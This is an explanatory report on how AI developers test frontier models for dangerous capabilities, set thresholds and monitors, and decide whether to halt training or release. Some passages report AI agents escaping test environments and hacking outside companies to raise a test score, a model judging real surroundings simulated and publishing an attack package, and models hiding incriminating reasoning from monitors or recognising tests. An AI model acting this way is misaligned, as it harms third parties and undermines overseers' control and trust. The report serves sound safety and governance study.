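# Early-warning evaluations in AI laboratories, and whether developers will halt projects that look unsafe

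## What are early-warning evaluations, and what counts as halting a project?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They run many of these tests before they finish a model, so that they still have time to add protections or stop work if a result is worrying. In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing an unreleased model, Astra. It did so well at hacking tasks that OpenAI could not rule out the most serious level of danger in its safety rules. OpenAI published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

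OpenAI could instead have stopped training Astra altogether, or carried on as before inside the company and only withheld the model from customers. These responses protect against different dangers, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a model.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. It starts with pretraining, in which it gathers a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes about a new model).

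Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. The tasks often involve running code or using other software, so a model can act in the world during training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training also accounts for a growing share of what models can do. A developer that tested a model only at the end of pretraining would miss the abilities it gained afterward.

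For this reason, developers save copies of the model along the way, known as snapshots, and test several of them. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which helps testers better see what the model could do for someone who got past them.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses its own model. Outsiders tend to overlook it, though it can last for weeks and involve a lot of real work. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic, so it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the public learned what the model could do. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Claude models were writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by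 June.

Release is the last stage, and it can be partial. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because its skill at finding software flaws would also have helped attackers.

### Four kinds of halt

Work can stop at any of these points, and journalists tend to call all of the stops a "pause".

A developer can decline to start a training run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident prompted the decision. The delay runs from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei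 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Existing models stay in use throughout.

A developer can also stop a run that has begun. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a security test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Stopping a run destroys nothing, since the developer can resume from the last snapshot. But it can be unclear whether a developer has stopped a run or not yet started it. In August OpenAI described its largest "planned" reinforcement learning run as on hold. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*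 (2026), it wrote that it had "restarted" a large run. An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether the run had ever begun.

A developer can also withhold a model from internal use. OpenAI's decision of 7 August was largely of this kind, though activities that met the new controls could continue. Anthropic's 24-hour review was another example. A narrower one is the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November, during which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Such waits matter more as AI does more of the research, because researchers cannot use a withheld model to help build its successor.

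Delaying release is the most familiar kind of halt and the easiest for outsiders to see. It keeps a dangerous tool away from the public, but it doesn't stop thieves from copying the weights from the developer's servers or a model from misbehaving on the company's own network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and no release was involved.

Press coverage shows how easily these are confused. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a slower release in its headline but a "pause in its development" in its text, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, more precisely described a pause in some internal work. Amodei's November essay led to two different headlines on the same day. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led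 with training, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with release. Both headlines were accurate, because Anthropic had announced both a delay in training and a pause in releases, but a reader who saw only one would have misunderstood what had stopped.

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) argued for pacing that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stressing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a powerful one might go wrong. He believed the extra time would be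 worthwhile now because researchers can learn plenty from current models. Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

A halt stops a particular activity until some condition is met. Pacing concerns how fast one kind of work moves relative to another. A company could in principle pace itself without ever stopping a training run, by training less often or by moving staff and computing power to safety work.

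In practice halting and pacing overlap, since a short halt is one way to slow down. Amodei presented the six-week delay as an instance of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent because he was rejecting a stop to AI development as a whole and accepting a brief stop to one stage of one company's work. His proposals for legislation go further than voluntary delay. They include pacing through compulsory halts, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

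### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

What should set off a halt? Developers have mostly answered with a chain of tests, thresholds and promised responses.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and those discussed here mostly test abilities that could cause grave harm. OpenAI's further work on Astra is an example from cybersecurity. The company first ran ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a fresh version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two flaws that were outside this set and that nobody had reported. When experts directed the model at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it broke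 through the defences of both. In biology, testers may run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to a model helps novices with relevant tasks. For automated AI research, they can give models and human researchers the same day-long research problem and compare the results.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place or stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. One of Anthropic's biology thresholds covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science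 degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI is compressing two years of progress into one.

None of these is a test score. They are descriptions in ordinary language, and someone has to judge whether the scores add up to the description. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview system card that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the biology threshold just described. (How developers track a model's approach to such a line is a subject in itself.)

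The threshold a model reaches can determine whether the question is about halting deployment or halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Because of this rule, the Astra result affected development, whereas a lower rating would have mainly affected the launch. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower for cybersecurity.

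A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, compared the two main kinds to locking a front door and a back door. Locking the front door means making the model refuse ordinary users who ask for something like a weapon recipe. Locking the back door means using information security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, since they could then train the refusals away. Developers also add monitoring, which at OpenAI includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity while it works and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

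Some companies group safeguards into named safety levels. The best known is Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which for biology includes classifiers, filters that check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic once used the term "AI Safety Levels" for both the thresholds and the safeguards, but since February 2026 it has used the term only for the safeguards.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model reaches a stated ability, it will either have stated safeguards in place or pause work until it does. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer would then need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal it. If the developer could not yet provide this assurance, it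 would halt further work on capabilities until it could.

Halting is therefore the fallback for when safeguards are not ready. If they are ready, the company adds them and continues, as has usually happened. In 2025, several developers found that they could not rule out from their tests that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, they released the models with extra safeguards. OpenAI took a similar course with Astra, but with more delay. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, judged its safeguards sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon.

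### Where the commitments came from

The approach dates from 2023, when researchers were proposing that developers test their models for extreme risks and had to work out what the tests should be for. METR, with advisers including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, formulated the if-then version early that year. Painter thought its main attraction was that it avoided a stale argument about how soon AI would become dangerous, on which people disagreed mostly by instinct. A company that makes a conditional promise doesn't have to do anything if the sceptics are right and the dangerous abilities never appear, and it has a response ready if they are wrong. He had also seen companies hire more people for security work once their leaders realised that leaving it unfinished could delay their next model.

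Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk and publish how they would stay within them. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

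The policies that followed did not all match that promise. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight (all but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had set conditions for halting development. Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

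### Who decides

The decision still rests largely with the developer. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, and a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Both companies let outsiders test their models, but the findings are one input to an internal judgement.

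The developer also bears the expense and the delay. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The developer therefore runs the test, reads the result and bears the losses from stopping. Can people in that position be expected to stop when the signs are bad? If not, who else could make them stop?

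## How do laboratories track how close a model is to danger?

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist start an epidemic, so developers test indirectly. They choose a way the harm could happen, work out what ability a model would need, and test for that ability or a similar one.

### From a feared harm to a test score

Laboratories start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, how an AI model might help them and what stops them now. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's policy shows how a company can turn a broad fear into something it can observe. Meta begins with an outcome, such as known biological weapons of medium impact spreading to people of low or moderate skill, then lists the conditions it would require. One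 is that small groups of such people can consistently carry out the relevant laboratory work. Researchers can at least study whether a model makes that easier.

The developer then turns the threat model into a capability threshold. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, the main thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main paths Google foresees. A threshold such as "helps someone make a weapon" needs a baseline, because the model's help has to be compared with the help available from something else. For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, it could overlook a large increase in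 capability that built up over many small steps.

To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices, checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Developers usually start with the cheaper tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets an "indicative threshold" for automated tests, and a score above it can lead to a slower study by experts.

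The score also depends on how hard the testers try. To draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, testers give it tools and software that lets it plan and retry (scaffolding), let it reason at length, and allow it many attempts. Repeated attempts alone can raise the score. Suppose a model finds a working attack in one attempt out of five. A tester who allowed a single attempt would report 20%, but given ten independent attempts and a way to recognise success, the model would find at least one working attack about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

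Google tests conservatively because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than the company puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI development. In that area, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

Good elicitation takes time. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its online log of policy changes that some of its tests in the first year had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of testing three days late, and explained that the delay had given staff time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but companies will often have to trade earlier warnings against more thorough tests.

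### Alerts and written reports

Testers can compare the result with an alert threshold, which is set below the capability threshold to leave time to act. Google DeepMind (2024) based its original scheme on this idea and promised to run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. In the current version, an alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

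After an alert, Google's staff and, where needed, outside experts estimate how far the model is from the critical level and draw up a response, usually a set of safeguards. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This option is sensible in that any alert threshold is partly a guess about distance, but a company could also use it to move a threshold it finds inconvenient.

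A risk report is a developer's written account of the evidence on what a model can do, what safeguards surround it and how much danger remains. Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026. They quantify the risk across all the models it has deployed, and the company can update them between editions when an individual model changes the assessment.

These reports came about partly because of problems with the tests. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But the company had found it increasingly hard to rule out a crossing with confidence, and the judgement was more subjective than it liked. It therefore published a "sabotage risk report" on the model, although its policy required such an account only for models above the threshold. The account had to cover the most pressing ways in which a model pursuing its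 own aims could do harm, and what the company had done about each.

Outsiders sometimes check these documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one section of the August 2026 report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

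Google's equivalent is a residual risk assessment. It can cover how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely Google will offer the model, and how often people have attempted the relevant kind of misuse. For a model at a critical level, Google adds a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Google can also consider what other companies offer. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. So Google sets its thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but judges its releases partly relative to competitors' models. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

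### Three schemes side by side

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels from 2023 until February 2026. Each capability threshold called for a package of safeguards. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, for instance, needed both parts of ASL-3, one against theft of the weights and one against misuse. Anthropic planned the misuse part in four layers:

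- controls on who gets access
- filters that work during the conversation
- slower monitoring afterward
- a rapid response when someone finds a way around the rest

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 is built mainly around Risk Reports, which describe the present danger, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's planned safety work. It kept the capability thresholds, with some changes. In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold for automated research, which concerns AI compressing two years of progress into one, refers to the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power, so the overall pace of progress may not double.

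Under this scheme, crossing a threshold mostly obliges Anthropic to make a convincing written case about the risk. Since April the policy has also noted that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, now provides some scrutiny of the Responsible Scaling Officer's decisions. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval.

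OpenAI tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical level opens a new route with no clear precedent. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

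OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and suitable security while it develops one. Critical models need the full safeguards during development too, a stricter rule that first applied to Astra. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, so the same internal body helps to define the danger and judge the response.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. It confirmed that the Preparedness Framework would continue to define OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

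Version 3.1 of Google's safety framework, published in April 2026, sets critical levels for misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for AI research. It also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

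The requirements at a critical level depend on the danger. For misuse, Google must show that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model outside the company. For AI research, it must also do so before high-risk internal use. Neither condition applies to further training, but security requirements against theft do. Google recommends stricter security as the stakes rise, with the strictest standard for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. However, it can accept a lower standard if that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

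| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main structure | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap | High and Critical levels | Critical and tracked levels, with alert thresholds below the critical ones |
| What crossing a level requires | A written case about the remaining risk, with safeguards such as ASL-3 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Adequate security, and safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level |
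| When | Reports cover deployed models, with updates in between | High: security in development, full safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards in development too | Security: at every stage. Other safeguards: before release, and for AI research before high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | Responsible Scaling Officer, with some oversight by the trust | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice and under a board committee | An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name |

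The biggest difference between these levels is that only OpenAI's Critical level calls for the full set of safeguards while a model is still in training. Google can keep training a model that could greatly assist a cyberattack, and employees can keep using it, as long as security is adequate. Google considers background checks and limits on access enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. That may well be right, but a model can also do damage from inside the company without any employee intending it, as OpenAI's July break-in showed. Google covers that danger separately, under its levels for AI research and misalignment.

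### Why the alert must come early

How far below the threshold an alert should be depends on how much a model can improve before its next test. This is easiest to see with an ability that researchers measure on a single scale.

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then have models attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ). Here *h* is the "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a human needs, and the model itself may take minutes to do a task that takes a person hours.

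In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024 on. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 40-hour tasks needs much stronger safeguards, and runs its tests every six months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every *d* months, then over *m* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d*. With a four-month doubling time, the growth between tests is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The developer must therefore set its alert at about 14 hours, roughly a third of the threshold, so that a model scoring just under the alert in January would still be just under 40 hours in July.

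Suppose the developer had instead set the alert at 30 hours. A model scores 29 hours in January, which doesn't trigger the alert. It passes 40 hours before the end of February, but nobody finds out until July.

If the horizon doubles every two months, it grows eightfold in the six months between tests, and the alert has to drop to 5 hours. That still leaves no time to act on the result. If the safeguards take two months to build, the calculation has to cover eight months instead of six.

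| Doubling time (illustrative) | Growth in six months | Alert for a 40-hour threshold | Alert if safeguards take two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

If weak elicitation reveals only half of the model's true horizon, every figure in the last two columns must be halved again.

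Testing more often helps a great deal. With a two-month doubling time, a developer that tested every month and needed two months to respond could set its alert at 14 hours instead of 2.5. Testing even more often would add little, because building safeguards would still take as long. The other way to gain time is to build them before the alert is triggered.

Laboratories can also set the alert too low. A model that completes 2.5-hour tasks is far from completing 40-hour tasks, and staff who see alarms that early will probably learn to treat them as routine.

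Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer below the danger level. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold growth that triggered a new test, a model that had just passed one test should not have been able to reach the danger level before the next.

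In practice, the buffer between a model's current abilities and dangerous ones was hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to measure it, and that its methods could not predict such distances with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead, and thought this was safe while abilities were improving smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the interval between assessments to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The second version of its policy called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

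The same kind of rule would work for effective compute or task length, although the scales differ. For example, a developer could retest after a fourfold gain in task length or six months, whichever came first. If task length doubled every four months, the six-month limit would trigger the retest, after 2.8-fold growth. If it doubled every two months, the fourfold gain would trigger the retest after only four months. An alert set at a quarter of the danger threshold would give warning in both cases, leaving at least two months to build safeguards at the slower pace but possibly no time at the faster one. A rule based only on time fails when progress speeds up, which is when warning matters most.

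This works only if someone notices the fourfold gain. Google runs a quick check on selected snapshots of a model after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of its early-warning tests. If the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement about its risks, Google carries out a full assessment. It can also test more often, or adjust its alerts, if progress is reducing the safety margin.

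### Watching models as they train and work

Even frequent tests cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. Developers also watch what their models do during training and everyday work inside the company, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's system as of March 2026, when it was still fairly simple. After a coding agent finished a session, another model read the record, including the agent's tool use and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to a person. Because the review took place after the session, it couldn't prevent anything the agent did during it.

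OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions in a task. An agent may open a settings file, copy a password and connect to another server, and each step can look ordinary until someone reads all three together.

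The system that OpenAI described in October has four automated layers, with people at the end. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers them from zero:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model as it runs.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour.
- Layer 2 is an agent that looks into suspicious cases.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.

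When the alarm flags signs of misalignment or actions that nobody authorised, human responders take over and try to step in before the incident gets worse. Layering the checks also saves money, because a probe adds little to the cost of running a model and can check everything, whereas properly investigating every session would be far too expensive.

Laboratories also need to be able to act on a warning in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and release. Models in training work in closed environments without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a stop, and the system must cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*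 (2026). This is the smallest kind of halt and probably the easiest to carry out, because restarting costs the company almost nothing.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can also become less reliable if developers use the results in training. A model that is penalised whenever a monitor flags its reasoning may learn to leave the incriminating part out of what it writes while continuing the behaviour, so the monitor no longer detects it. Developers therefore have to be careful about using monitors' findings in training, even to correct bad behaviour.

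OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of its internal traffic. Outside testers have found gaps in such monitoring (e.g. Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

A company can publish what its monitors find, but it decides how. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, explained how the company would track, investigate and disclose cases, and included six reports on worrying or unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Google reserves closer monitoring for models at its tracked level for stealth and awareness. It periodically reassesses the risk from these models and, if it finds internal use too risky, adds safeguards such as reading the chain of thought in high-risk work.

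Most of these arrangements let work continue until something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for reversing this default in training, so that developers would have to justify continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run in structured safety documentation before going ahead. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

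## Are the tests clear enough to justify stopping?

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that in some cases it could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. Its main example was biology, where the models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and conceded that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

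Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives the figures for the most direct test, a planning exercise in which participants had two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who had only the internet scored 25%, while people who could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its danger line at 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%. It gave the 63% a margin of 13 points either way, so the true score could have been above or below the line. Every participant also made mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

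The groups were also small, with eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute found no human uplift trials at the six other developers it looked at, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, whose results it described as ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for that trial, and Anthropic employees helped design and run it.

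The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use.

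Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. But the AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

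Too few people finished for the trial to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help. The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted 12% and 27%, and several lowered their estimates of the risk afterward.

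The models tested in the trial were out of date by the time it ended. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors counted four new frontier models that appeared while it was running. The trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author proposed running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests done in between. That would help, but developers would still be making decisions about each new model using trial results from an older one.

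### Tests that every new model passes

If a model fails a biology test, that is good evidence that it isn't dangerous, because a model that cannot answer a virologist's routine questions probably can't guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. But passing the test doesn't show that a model could do this, since answering questions is only one part of the work.

Researchers call a test saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes one model from another, or safe models from dangerous ones. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialist questions with images, is saturated and no longer useful as an early warning. Human experts score 22.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.7% in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% a year later. Every model Anthropic listed beats the experts, so the company now reports the score only to follow the trend.

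The problem goes beyond biology. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic admitting that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than it had been in earlier reports.

Developers can write harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used that autumn. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have seen the answers in training. But the sample is small, OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it is hard to say what score should count as dangerous.

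### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody got it to use the ability. The wet-lab trial shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a picture of their work, which the models could have checked for mistakes. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so underuse can't be the whole explanation.

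*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen correctly, because the pieces they requested included the right ones. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method to join the pieces.

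That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied. Bad advice from the models may have caused much of what had looked like clumsiness in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. A repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

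A developer's reassuring result can therefore become outdated even if nobody does anything wrong. The trial measured what beginners could get out of those models that summer, but people learn to use models better, and others build tools around them.

### Models that recognise a test

Most tests depend on a model behaving under test as it would elsewhere. This has become a weaker assumption. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

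Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in, Anthropic began searching its old test records. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that models had gained unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and had hacked real websites in three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, described one such case in a letter to Anthropic. The model, Mythos 5, correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that they were simulated.

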